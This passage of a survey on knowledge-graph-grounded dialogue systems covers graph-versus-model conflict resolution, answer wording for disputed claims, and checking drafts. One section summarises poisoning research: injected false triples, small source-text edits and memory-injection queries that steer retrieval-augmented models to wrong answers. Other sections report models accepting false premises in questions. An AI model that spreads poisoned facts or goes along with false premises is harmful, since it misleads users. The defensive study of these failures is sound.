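AdaCAD responds to each question, but Pham and Tran argue that it responds to the wrong thing. In the example with "Lenin" and "Watson", the divergence is about 0.06. Swapping the two sets of probabilities makes the facts move the model towards "Watson" but leaves the divergence unchanged. AdaCAD would therefore amplify the facts equally in both cases, although they are false in one and true in the other.

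Despite this symmetry, false triples caused slightly larger disagreements on average in the tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.335 on the wrong-branch version and 0.284 on the clean one. The divergence is therefore a weak sign that the graph is wrong, but AdaCAD amplifies the graph's influence more as the divergence grows.

Among the wrong-branch cases, the weight was 0.345 when Llama's unaided answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. Pham and Tran conclude that the divergence can detect a conflict but not show which side is right. A more direct test would compare conflicts where the graph is right with conflicts where the model is right.

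The harm is clearer on the 267 questions where Llama's unaided answer was right and the graph was wrong. The plain reader gave a wrong answer to 20% of these and mostly abstained on the rest. CAD gave a wrong answer to 48% and AdaCAD to 70%, and neither was right noticeably more often than the plain reader. On clean graphs, though, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods with Llama.

Newer decoding methods use more than the divergence. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also measures how far the most probable token leads the second, both with and without the facts. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) distinguishes cases where the facts should correct the model, where the model should override the facts, and where the two agree. The argument about symmetry doesn't apply to a measure of confidence in each prediction, with and without the facts, although a confident prediction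 can still be wrong.

### Joining a prior to evidence

To decide who is right, a system needs to know how often each side has been right in past conflicts (the prior) and whether anything about this conflict favours one side (the evidence, $E$). Bayes' rule combines them:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{graph right}\mid E)}{P(\text{model right}\mid E)}=\log\frac{\rho_g}{\rho_m}+\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{graph right})}{P(E\mid\text{model right})}$$

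Here $\rho_g$ and $\rho_m$ are the shares of past conflicts in which the graph and the model were right. The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the evidence shifts the prior up or down. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would barely shift the prior if it had the same distribution whether the graph or the model was right.

Suppose a builder has checked 100 past conflicts, and the graph was right in 80, the model in 15 and neither in 5. In a new conflict, the system samples the model's answer several times and gets the same answer every time. The builder knows from earlier checks that this happens four times as often when the model is right as when it is wrong. The log odds that the graph rather than the model is right are the sum of the prior, $\ln(80/15)\approx1.67$, and the evidence, $\ln(1/4)\approx-1.39$. The sum is about 0.29, so the odds still favour the graph by 4 to 3.

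To get probabilities, the builder multiplies each count by the weight of the evidence and divides by the total. The table also shows a less reliable graph, with past rates of 60, 30 and 10.

| | Graph right | Model right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graph: past conflicts | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| After the evidence | 80 × 1 = 80 | 15 × 4 = 60 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Probability | **0.55** | 0.41 | 0.03 |
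| Second graph: past conflicts | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After the evidence | 60 × 1 = 60 | 30 × 4 = 120 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Probability | 0.32 | **0.63** | 0.05 |

The same behaviour from the model leads to opposite decisions, because the two graphs have different records.

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, an answer that is right with probability $q$ has an expected score of $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. This is positive only if $q$ is above 0.5, so the system should answer in both cases, though its expected gain in the first is only 0.1 points. If a wrong answer loses two points, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the system should abstain in both cases.

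The prior probability that the graph is wrong has to come from cases where the graph and the model conflict, not from the graph's overall error rate. A graph with errors in 2% of its triples may well be wrong in 20% of its conflicts with a good model, because the two usually agree where the graph is right. The prior should also depend on the relation. A model's training data is often out of date about who runs a company, but rarely about who wrote a famous book.

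The factor of four needs checking for each model too. In one of Pham and Tran's examples, the model named the same wrong doctoral adviser for the biologist Richard Dawkins in all six samples.

### How the combined approach scored

Pham and Tran built a system that uses both a prior and evidence:

1. The language model reads the question and the facts and writes short notes from its parametric knowledge, which can confirm, contradict or add to the facts. It does this six times.
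2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it.
3. The language model reads the facts and the notes, then states separately what the graph's answer is, what its own answer is and whether they conflict.
4. A trained selector gives each candidate answer a probability. The user supplies $\pi$, and the selector raises or lowers the graph's candidates accordingly. It answers if the best candidate is above 0.5 and otherwise abstains.

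For example, raising $\pi$ from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplies the odds of a graph-based candidate by nine, which would raise a probability of 0.4 to about 0.86. The selector leaves the probability of the model's own candidate unchanged, whereas an exact calculation would lower it. The system therefore keeps the model's answer somewhat too often when $\pi$ is high.

The comparison covered thirteen other methods and used the four versions of each of 675 questions. The table shows some of the results, with $\pi=0.25$ for the new system. USC, the best of the other methods with Qwen, samples several answers and has the model pick the most consistent one.

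| Model and method | All | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: plain reader | 22.6 | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen: USC | 29.4 | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen: Astute RAG | 21.7 | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen: GenRead | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen: new system | 45.3 | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama: plain reader | 27.5 | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
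| Llama: CAD | 16.3 | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama: AdaCAD | 15.0 | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama: new system | 35.0 | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 |

Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, the Qwen system's overall score fell to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's. The plain reader's prompt allowed Qwen to use its own knowledge, but when the graph was wrong, it correctly answered only 8% of the questions it could answer unaided. With the notes, this rose to 67%.

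A missing triple had a similar but milder effect. With the broken version, Qwen's plain reader abstained on 31% of the questions it could answer without a graph.

The overall scores exaggerate the benefit for most real graphs, because only one in four of the tested subgraphs is clean. When Pham and Tran mixed clean and wrong-branch versions in other proportions and set $\pi$ to the true share, the Qwen system beat the best other method by 21 points at 50% clean, 11 at 75%, and 3.5 at 90%, where the lead was not statistically significant. They also designed the system on GRACE questions, and anyone building such a system would have to estimate $\pi$.

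The system gives the user more warning, though. On wrong-branch subgraphs, Qwen's plain reader gave a wrong answer and mentioned no conflict in 69% of cases, compared with 11% for the new system. Nobody has tested whether users notice these warnings.

Pham and Tran also tried letting the model delete triples it judged false. It recognised false triples fairly well, but deleting them worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Once a relation was deleted, the model tended to conclude that it lacked the information to answer.

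### No gain where the model lacks the knowledge

The approach can't help if the model's own answers are wrong. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time. The new system scored 2.0, well below the plain reader's 11.4. Raising $\pi$ to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8, because it then mostly followed the retrieved text. On another set of Wikidata questions, which Qwen could seldom answer unaided, the system scored 2.7 and the plain reader 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

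The selector can also be badly wrong about material it wasn't trained on. One external test, ClashEval, used documents instead of triples, and 89% of the documents contained a deliberate error. The selector gave Llama's answers an average probability of 0.49 of being right, but only 18% were. The system still beat the plain reader, but GenRead, which ignores the documents and often abstains, did much better.

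A system built on a graph of a company's products or a town's restaurants should follow the graph or abstain, because the model will have few correct facts of its own to add. A stronger model than the two in these tests would presumably have more to add about famous people, places and books.

### Who can change a graph

The errors described so far have been accidental, or at least unrelated to any particular question. People can also corrupt a graph on purpose, which researchers call poisoning.

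Anyone can edit most Wikidata items, although only administrators can delete an item. Fewer people can edit a company's own graph, but if a program extracts the triples from web pages, anyone who writes one of those pages can influence the graph. *KEPo* (2026) studies this kind of influence. Users can also write to a graph if the system stores what they say in conversation. Pham and Tran cite an experiment in which ordinary queries put false records into an AI agent's memory in more than 95% of attempts. This is another reason to keep users' claims out of the domain graph.

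### How much damage poisoning does

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, added at most 20 false triples to each question's subgraph, which had about 4,200 triples on average in WebQSP. They measured the F1 score of four methods before and after the change. For comparison, they added the same number of false triples at random. SubgraphRAG, the only method not introduced earlier, scores each triple separately with a small trained network.

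| Method | No false triples | Random false triples | Targeted false triples | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 46% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 25% |
| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 12% |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 10% |

Random errors did little harm, so a system that handles ordinary mistakes well hasn't been shown to withstand deliberate ones. The weak point was retrieval, which returned at least one of the false triples for over 90% of the questions in the two methods that Zhao and colleagues examined more closely.

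They suggest that Graph-constrained Reasoning held up best because a separate, general-purpose model chooses the final answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the F1 score of Reasoning on Graphs still fell by 39% when they had GPT-4 write its final answers.

Small edits to source documents can also corrupt the graphs built from them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that changing less than 0.05% of the source text cut accuracy from 95% to 50%, and that such edits got past existing defences. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), building a graph makes older attacks on text retrieval less effective but allows new ones that affect many questions at once.

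Turning a document into triples may also make its errors harder to recognise. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini documents containing false answers. With nearly identical prompts, it answered 71% of questions correctly from the text but only 11% from a graph built from the same documents. The triples may have lost the surrounding details that made the errors obvious. When the model was also invited to use its own knowledge, it detected every error, but its accuracy rose only to 35%. These results come from a small, older model.

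### Defences

The formula for combining a prior with evidence does not by itself protect against tampering. If a graph was right in 80% of past conflicts, that figure reflects accidental errors. It gives no information about a fact that someone has deliberately falsified, so the system may wrongly favour the graph. Pham and Tran say that their method doesn't protect against targeted attacks.

The most obvious safeguard is to restrict who can write to the graph. None of these studies measured its effect, but since a few triples can do harm, they suggest that even a small number of unchecked contributors matters. The restriction also has to cover the source documents, because locking the database achieves little if a program keeps adding triples from any web page it finds.

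Type rules won't find a plausible falsehood, but reviewing edits can catch some of what gets through. The builder can answer questions from a checked copy of the graph and hold back new statements until someone has approved them. Shenoy and colleagues counted 76.5 million statements removed from Wikidata, which shows that its editors clean up on a large scale, but the count doesn't measure how quickly they find deliberate falsehoods.

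Provenance lets the builder remove everything that came from a bad source, although it doesn't keep false statements out. The builder can also record past conflicts for each source, so that a newly added website doesn't benefit from the reputation of a national library.

GRACE provides some indirect evidence that independent sources could help. Qwen's plain reader scored −63.9 when the subgraph contained only the false answer, but 46.5 when it also contained the right one. A second source that supplies the right answer could therefore prevent much of the damage, provided that it is independent and retrieval returns both answers.

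The model's disagreement with the graph can also help editors decide what to check. With Qwen, Pham and Tran's system reported a conflict for 77% of wrong-branch subgraphs and 13% of clean ones. If those rates held for a graph that was wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, the system would flag about 140 questions, including 15 of the 20 errors. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but editors would have about 140 answers to check instead of 1,000.

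## Wording facts, disputed claims and opinions in the answer

Labels in the graph help only if the wording of the answer reflects them. A system that has retrieved both claims to Mont Blanc's summit can still present Italy's claim as fact by writing "The summit lies on the border between France and Italy."

### Six ways to word a statement

| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assert it | An undisputed fact that doesn't change | "Bryan Singer directed X-Men 2." |
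| Assert it with a date or source | An undisputed fact that changes, or depends on how someone measured it | "Surveyors measured Mont Blanc at 4,807.47 metres in September 2026." |
| Attribute it | Someone's opinion, or a claim that nobody has assessed | "Two of the three guests who mentioned the breakfast liked it." |
| Set out the disagreement | A disputed claim | "France and Italy disagree about the summit." |
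| Offer a view, marked as a view | An opinion, when the user wants advice | "For a quiet weekend, I'd pick the smaller hotel." |
| Abstain | Retrieval found nothing, or the evidence is too weak | "I have a population figure, but no date for it." |

Plain assertion should be the default, because listeners read meaning into any added words. "According to Wikidata, Bryan Singer directed X-Men 2" is true, but it may suggest that someone disagrees. A written system can link to the source beside the sentence, and a spoken one can name it when the user asks.

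An answer that attributes a claim should name the source, because "some people say" could refer to a government, a survey or one person. A system can state that nobody knows Shakespeare's date of birth, but if a date is merely missing from the graph, it should say that it has no record of it.

An opinion that nearly everyone shares, such as "Genocide is wrong", also calls for plain assertion.

### Three questions about Mont Blanc

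| Question | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| How high is Mont Blanc? | "Some surveyors say 4,807 metres, but others say 4,810." | "About 4,807 metres. Surveyors measured 4,807.47 in September 2026, including the ice on top, which changes from year to year." |
| Which country is the summit in? | "It's in France, although some people claim it for Italy." | "France and Italy disagree. France says the whole summit is French. Italy says the border runs over it, so each country owns half." |
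| Is it the finest climb in the Alps? | "Yes, Mont Blanc is the finest climb in the Alps." | "That depends on what you want. It's the highest mountain in the Alps and people have climbed it since 1786, but the usual routes get crowded. I'd choose it for the history, and somewhere else for solitude." |

Both heights in the first bad answer come from the same chamber of surveyors, one from 2026 and the other from 2001. Without the dates, a change in the ice looks like a disagreement between experts. The good answer avoids this by including the month.

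The bad answer about the summit states France's position as fact. It also calls the Italian government "some people" and gets Italy's position wrong, since Italy says it owns half the summit, not all of it. The word "claim" casts doubt on only one side. The good answer uses "says" for both countries.

The bad answer about the climb presents a matter of taste as a property of the mountain. "Opinions differ" would avoid that mistake but wouldn't help someone plan a holiday. The good answer gives facts that bear on the choice, then a recommendation for each kind of climber, and "I'd" marks the recommendation as a view. Some builders may dislike "I'd" because it suggests a climber's experience. They can use "a good choice for the history" instead, which also marks the recommendation as a view.

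### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on similar problems for more than twenty years. Their policy, *Neutral point of view*, requires articles to represent fairly, and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published. It includes several rules about wording:

- Don't state opinions as facts. In the policy's own example, an article shouldn't say that genocide is an evil action, but it may report that a named person described it as the epitome of human evil.
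- Don't state seriously contested claims as facts. If reliable sources conflict, the article should present their positions as conflicting.
- Don't state facts as opinions. Editors should state uncontested claims from reliable sources directly, and shouldn't word them so that they appear contested.
- Prefer language that neither sympathises with the subject nor disparages it.
- Indicate how prominent each opposing view is.

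The warning against stating facts as opinions is easy to overlook because adding "according to" feels cautious. But "According to geologists, the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old" implies that the age is disputed, so an article that attributes every sentence this way is not neutral.

Under the policy's due weight provisions, the space each view gets depends on its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public or among editors. The policy quotes a test by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters who are easy to name. A view held by only a tiny minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view. For example, the article on the Earth leaves out modern believers in a flat Earth, who have their own article.

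Due weight applies more strictly in a conversation, where an answer may be only two sentences long. A system asked for the Earth's age should give only the age. If the user asks what creationists believe, the system can describe their view and add that the geological evidence contradicts it.

A short answer about Mont Blanc's summit has room for little more than the two governments' positions. If the user then asks who is right, treating the positions equally would no longer be quite neutral, because IGN, the French mapping agency, acknowledges in its notes that the published work on the question favours Italy. The system should mention this, attribute it to the agency, and make clear that the two governments still haven't settled the matter.

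A builder can't copy the policy unchanged. An encyclopedia can avoid saying that genocide is wrong, since its readers can draw their own conclusion from the article. But a user who asks a dialogue system whether genocide is wrong would find it strange, and perhaps alarming, to get only a list of people who think it is.

### Matching the answer to the type of conflict

Retrieved sources can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with controversy. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with Google search results for each. Human annotators sorted the questions by how the results conflicted, if they did. The researchers specified a suitable response for each type:

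| Type | Questions | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | One clear answer, without alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers (largest area, most passengers) without making it a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
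| Outdated information | 62 | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | The latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | The correct answer, ignoring the unreliable source |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by considering whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. For example, someone can accept both that one airport covers the most land and that another handles the most passengers. By this test, the two measured heights of Mont Blanc don't conflict once they have dates, but the two positions on its summit do.

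With an ordinary prompt, the tested models gave the expected type of response to only 59% to 68% of the questions, even though the search results supported at least 90% of the factual sentences in these answers. A model can therefore write well-supported sentences and still give the wrong impression, for example by presenting an old count of space station visitors and a new one as if the two conflicted.

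When Cattan and colleagues then told the models which type of conflict they faced, the share of suitable responses rose by an average of 24 percentage points. Even the best model identified the type correctly for only 65% of questions. Having the models predict the type before answering still raised the share of suitable responses by about 9 points.

The averages hide a large difference between types. The table shows the percentage of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode.

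| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

By default, the model handled real disagreement badly, usually because it gave only one side or strongly favoured one. Predicting the type doubled its score on those questions but slightly lowered it where the sources agreed. When models got undisputed questions wrong, they often hedged or offered several possible answers. Telling a model to look for disagreement may therefore lead it to find disagreement where there is none.

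This supports storing dispute labels in the graph, because the system can then give the model the type of each claim instead of having the model infer it. The gain would depend on how good the labels are, and this study did not test labels from a graph. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched people's on 89% of a sample of 100. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may benefit less from being given the type.

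A builder should also divide the category "conflicting opinions or research" by whether more research could settle the question. It could settle whether fasting helps people with diabetes, so that answer should state what the evidence supports so far and what is missing. Research couldn't settle whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, another of the questions, so that answer should explain what the disagreement depends on.

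### Stating how certain the system is

A spoken answer has no links or footnotes, so the user has to judge its reliability from the words and the voice. In *Voice in the Machine* (2023), Williams, Matuszek, Jokinen and colleagues recommend that designers make robots better at communicating how certain they are of particular claims and how much expertise they have in particular areas. They worry that people will trust robots too much. People tend to trust and obey a machine with a body, and a machine that talks seems more intelligent, even if it has no competence in the subject.

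They add that a robot may sometimes need to deliberately claim not to know something, or explain that nobody programmed it to discuss a subject. Their article is an opinion column and reports no experiment on whether such statements reduce overtrust. They also advise against using large language models for robots' speech at all, because the models are fluent but often inaccurate. Grounding addresses part of that objection, to the extent that it works.

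Phrases like "I'm fairly sure" suit problems with the system's own evidence, not disputes or opinions. "I'm fairly sure the summit is in France" is a bad answer about Mont Blanc, because the system's records establish quite firmly that two governments disagree. It also makes no sense to be 70% certain that Mont Blanc is the finest climb in the Alps, since that is a matter of opinion. When the evidence is in doubt, an expression of uncertainty is most useful when it identifies the problem. "If you mean the 1975 film" is more helpful than "I may be wrong", because it lets the user correct the system if it has picked the wrong Nashville.

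An expression of confidence or doubt should also depend on something the system has recorded, such as weak provenance or a low entity linking score, because a language model can generate "I'm certain" as fluently before a false statement as before a true one.

### Questions that assume something false

A user can introduce a false statement without asserting it. The question "Why did Italy give up its half of Mont Blanc's summit?" presupposes that Italy gave it up. If the system offers reasons, it confirms the false statement.

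Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how models handle questions with false assumptions about German politics. ("Ground" in their title refers to conversational grounding.) They took the positions of four parties on 38 issues from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties, and used them to write 882 questions. One was whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, opposed permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD supports these controls, but Llama 3 8B replied that there were signs of anger among voters.

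The researchers put each question to three models three times, and people classified the answers:

| Model | Accepted the false assumption | Unclear or evasive | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Missing knowledge explains only part of this. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly whether each party held each position, using one wording where "yes" was correct and another where "no" was. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the matching false assumption all three times in only 53% of cases. When it answered at most one of the six correctly, it accepted the assumption every time in 85% of cases.

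GPT-4o was also right on 89.5% of the direct questions when the correct answer was "yes", but on only 63.6% when it was "no". The researchers suggest that models copy the human habit of avoiding open contradiction to protect the other person's self-image. A preference for "yes" unrelated to this social habit would produce the same figures.

These are small or old models, and they answered without retrieved facts, so the percentages don't predict how a current grounded system would do. But retrieval won't necessarily solve the problem. A system that searches only for Italy's reasons may never fetch the triple that shows Italy still rejects the French position. It should therefore turn each assumption into a statement and look that up as well. What it finds determines the wording:

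- If the assumption is false, correct it before answering anything else: "Italy hasn't given it up. France has regarded the matter as closed since 1999, but Italy hasn't."
- If it is a disputed claim, as in "Why is the summit French?", attribute it: "France says it is, and relies on a treaty of 1796. Italy disagrees."
- If the graph has nothing on it, say so, and don't build an answer on it.

The correction can be short and polite, but it has to be explicit. In the study, many of the unclear answers neither accepted the assumption nor corrected it, so a user could easily have kept believing it.

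### Answers that change with the language

The language of a question can also determine which side of a dispute the user hears. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch demonstrated this in 2024 with BorderLines, a collection of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. In one of their examples, a model might assign the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea to a different country depending on whether the question was in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese, whereas a person who spoke all three languages would probably give the same answer each time. The researchers found many such inconsistencies, and found that changing the prompt could strengthen or weaken a model's bias.

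The models in those tests are now several generations old. The multiple-choice format also made them pick a country, even though the best answer would usually be that the territory is disputed. A model that always chose France for Mont Blanc's summit would be consistent, but it would still be wrong to state a disputed claim as fact.

Retrieval can bring the same problem back, because a search in French tends to find French documents. A follow-up dataset by Li and colleagues, BordIRLines, pairs the disputes with Wikipedia passages. They found that models answered more consistently and with less bias when given passages in several languages than when given only passages in the language of the question.

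A graph has an advantage here because Wikidata uses one identifier for the summit in every language, so a French and an Italian question can lead to the same record with both claims in it. The wording can still favor one side when the model translates that record. Even a place name may do this, since "Falkland Islands" is the British name and "Malvinas" the Argentine one. A builder can write the sentence that describes each important dispute once, have speakers of the languages involved check the translations, and have the model use the checked versions unchanged.

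### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI last revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Another of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

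In the 2025 version, under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI told models to describe significant views fairly and give each attention according to the evidence for it, an approach much like Wikipedia's policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

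Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), relies less on rules and more on judgement. It says Claude models should be accurate and comprehensive on political subjects, use neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public" don't. It should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". That condition is close to this design's test of agreement, and calls for balance on the $15 minimum wage but not on the age of the Earth or whether genocide is wrong.

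Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits. A debating club could have it argue one side, for instance.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

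The order's truth-seeking principle fits well with separating fact from disputed claims. Its neutrality principle is harder to apply, because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and whether that is a dogma is itself a contested political judgement. The exception for judgements that users can see is more useful to a builder, because it treats openly marked views differently from hidden ones.

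None of these documents shows how models behave in practice. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, using each company's own model as the judge in the main comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions and worse at avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are old now, but a builder should still expect a gap between a developer's rules and the answers users get.

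### Whether to withhold a view

Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often asked for information, such as where a candidate stands on an issue, which a system can answer with attributed facts. A builder still needs a rule for how the system should respond when a user asks for its opinion.

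There are good reasons for a dialogue system to withhold its view on a contested question. One system can nudge millions of people in the same direction, whereas a human adviser's bias reaches only a few, and the next adviser may lean the other way. Nobody can trace how the training text and the developer's choices produced the system's view. And if people overtrust talking machines, as Williams and colleagues argue, they may give that view more weight than it deserves.

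In a related argument, OpenAI writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Critics reply that a system can't really withhold its view, because it still chooses which facts to mention and in what order. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to suggest that "important context" can be separated from controversy. Silence can also express a view. Williams and colleagues warn that if a robot responds weakly or not at all to a sexist remark, people may conclude that the remark wasn't serious, or even that the robot approves.

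Withholding can also become evasion. Anthropic measures political even-handedness by comparing a model's answers to matching requests from opposing political sides. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude models did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the company repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

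A model that withholds its opinions on values can start to withhold facts too. In an example from OpenAI's first Model Spec, of May 2024, the model has stated the scientific consensus once, but the user insists that it agree that the Earth is flat. OpenAI recommended replying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, the kind of wording that Wikipedia's policy warns against.

The objection about choosing facts is correct, but it doesn't mean the system may as well take sides. A builder can publish the rule for choosing facts, such as due weight, and outsiders can check answers against it in a way they can't check a preference. The objections about silence and evasion apply to systems that withhold too much, but a system can affirm moral judgements that nearly everyone shares, state undisputed facts plainly, and hold back only its verdict on contested questions of value.

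A user might ask whether the US should have a $15 minimum wage. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum to $15 by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. A useful answer would give these estimates with their date and source, mention that economists disagree about the number of jobs, and explain that people who accept both figures can still weigh them differently. It could then say "I don't take sides on this", so the user knows the system is leaving out a verdict on purpose.

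When a user asks which of two hotels to book, the system should recommend one and label the recommendation as opinion. This can do little harm, and refusing would defeat the purpose of asking. But if a hotel chain pays for the system, it has an interest in the answer, so the builder should have the system disclose the payment along with the recommendation.

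## Checking a draft answer against the graph

Even with the right triples and clear wording rules, a model can write something the graph doesn't support. A system can catch some of these errors by checking the draft before the user sees it. It has to check each claim separately because one sentence often mixes true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies contained about 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

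### Eight claims about Mont Blanc

Suppose a user asks about the history of climbing Mont Blanc, and the model drafts this answer, which contains deliberate errors:

> Mont Blanc, the finest climb in the Alps, is 4,807 metres high, and its summit is in France. Jacques Balmat and Michel Paccard first climbed it in 1787. Marie Paradis climbed it in 1808, and Charles Dickens in 1846.

The check has four steps:

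1. Split the draft into atomic claims and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. Decide whether each claim is checkable, disputed or an opinion, using the test for kinds of statement.
3. Turn each checkable claim into a triple or a query. For the date, the query should ask when the first ascent took place, not whether it took place in 1787, so that it returns the graph's own date.
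4. Compare the result with the claim and label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

The last column of the table shows the labels from a program that skips step 2 and searches only for asserted triples.

| Claim | Kind | What this graph contains | Label without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mont Blanc is the finest climb in the Alps | Opinion | Nothing | Not found |
| 2. It is 4,807 metres high | Checkable | 4,807.47 metres in September 2026 | Supported |
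| 3. Its summit is in France | Disputed | France's claim and Italy's, neither asserted | Not found |
| 4. Balmat made the first ascent | Checkable | The same | Supported |
| 5. Paccard made the first ascent | Checkable | The same | Supported |
| 6. The first ascent was in 1787 | Checkable | 8 August 1786 | Contradicted |
| 7. Paradis climbed it in 1808 | Checkable | Nothing | Not found |
| 8. Dickens climbed it in 1846 | Checkable | Nothing | Not found |

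Paradis did climb Mont Blanc in 1808. The model invented Dickens's climb.

A different value in the graph contradicts a claim only if the relation allows a single value. A first ascent has one date, so a date of 1786 in the graph contradicts a claim of 1787. But thousands of people have climbed Mont Blanc, so triples that list Balmat and Paccard as climbers don't contradict a claim that Dickens climbed it. The builder has to mark which relations allow only one value, or the checker will treat true statements as errors.

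### Keep, correct, attribute, remove or abstain

The system can keep the supported claims, but it should add the date to the height. It should change 1787 to 1786 and log the correction in case the graph is wrong. It should attribute the claim about the summit and add Italy's position. It can keep the opinion if the wording marks it as a view.

For claims 7 and 8, the system should search another source before removing anything. Suppose a history of the Chamonix guides confirms Paradis's climb and doesn't mention Dickens. The revised answer could be:

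> Mont Blanc measured 4,807 metres in September 2026. Jacques Balmat and Michel Paccard first climbed it in 1786, and Marie Paradis climbed it in 1808. France says the summit is French, while Italy says the border runs over it. The mountain is a good choice for anyone who enjoys mountaineering history.

Deleting a claim isn't enough if it was the answer to the user's question. If the user had asked whether Dickens climbed Mont Blanc, deleting claim 8 would leave several facts about other people. The system should then abstain and say it has no record of such a climb, which is different from saying he never made one.

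### Early methods for repairing a draft

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) first trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and had people judge 1,500 of its replies. Depending on the method used to pick tokens, 21% to 40% of the replies contained hallucinations, mostly wrong names. Their method therefore checks only names. A small language model, which they trained on replies with deliberately swapped names, marks doubtful names. A second component uses the surrounding text to choose replacements from the nearby part of the graph.

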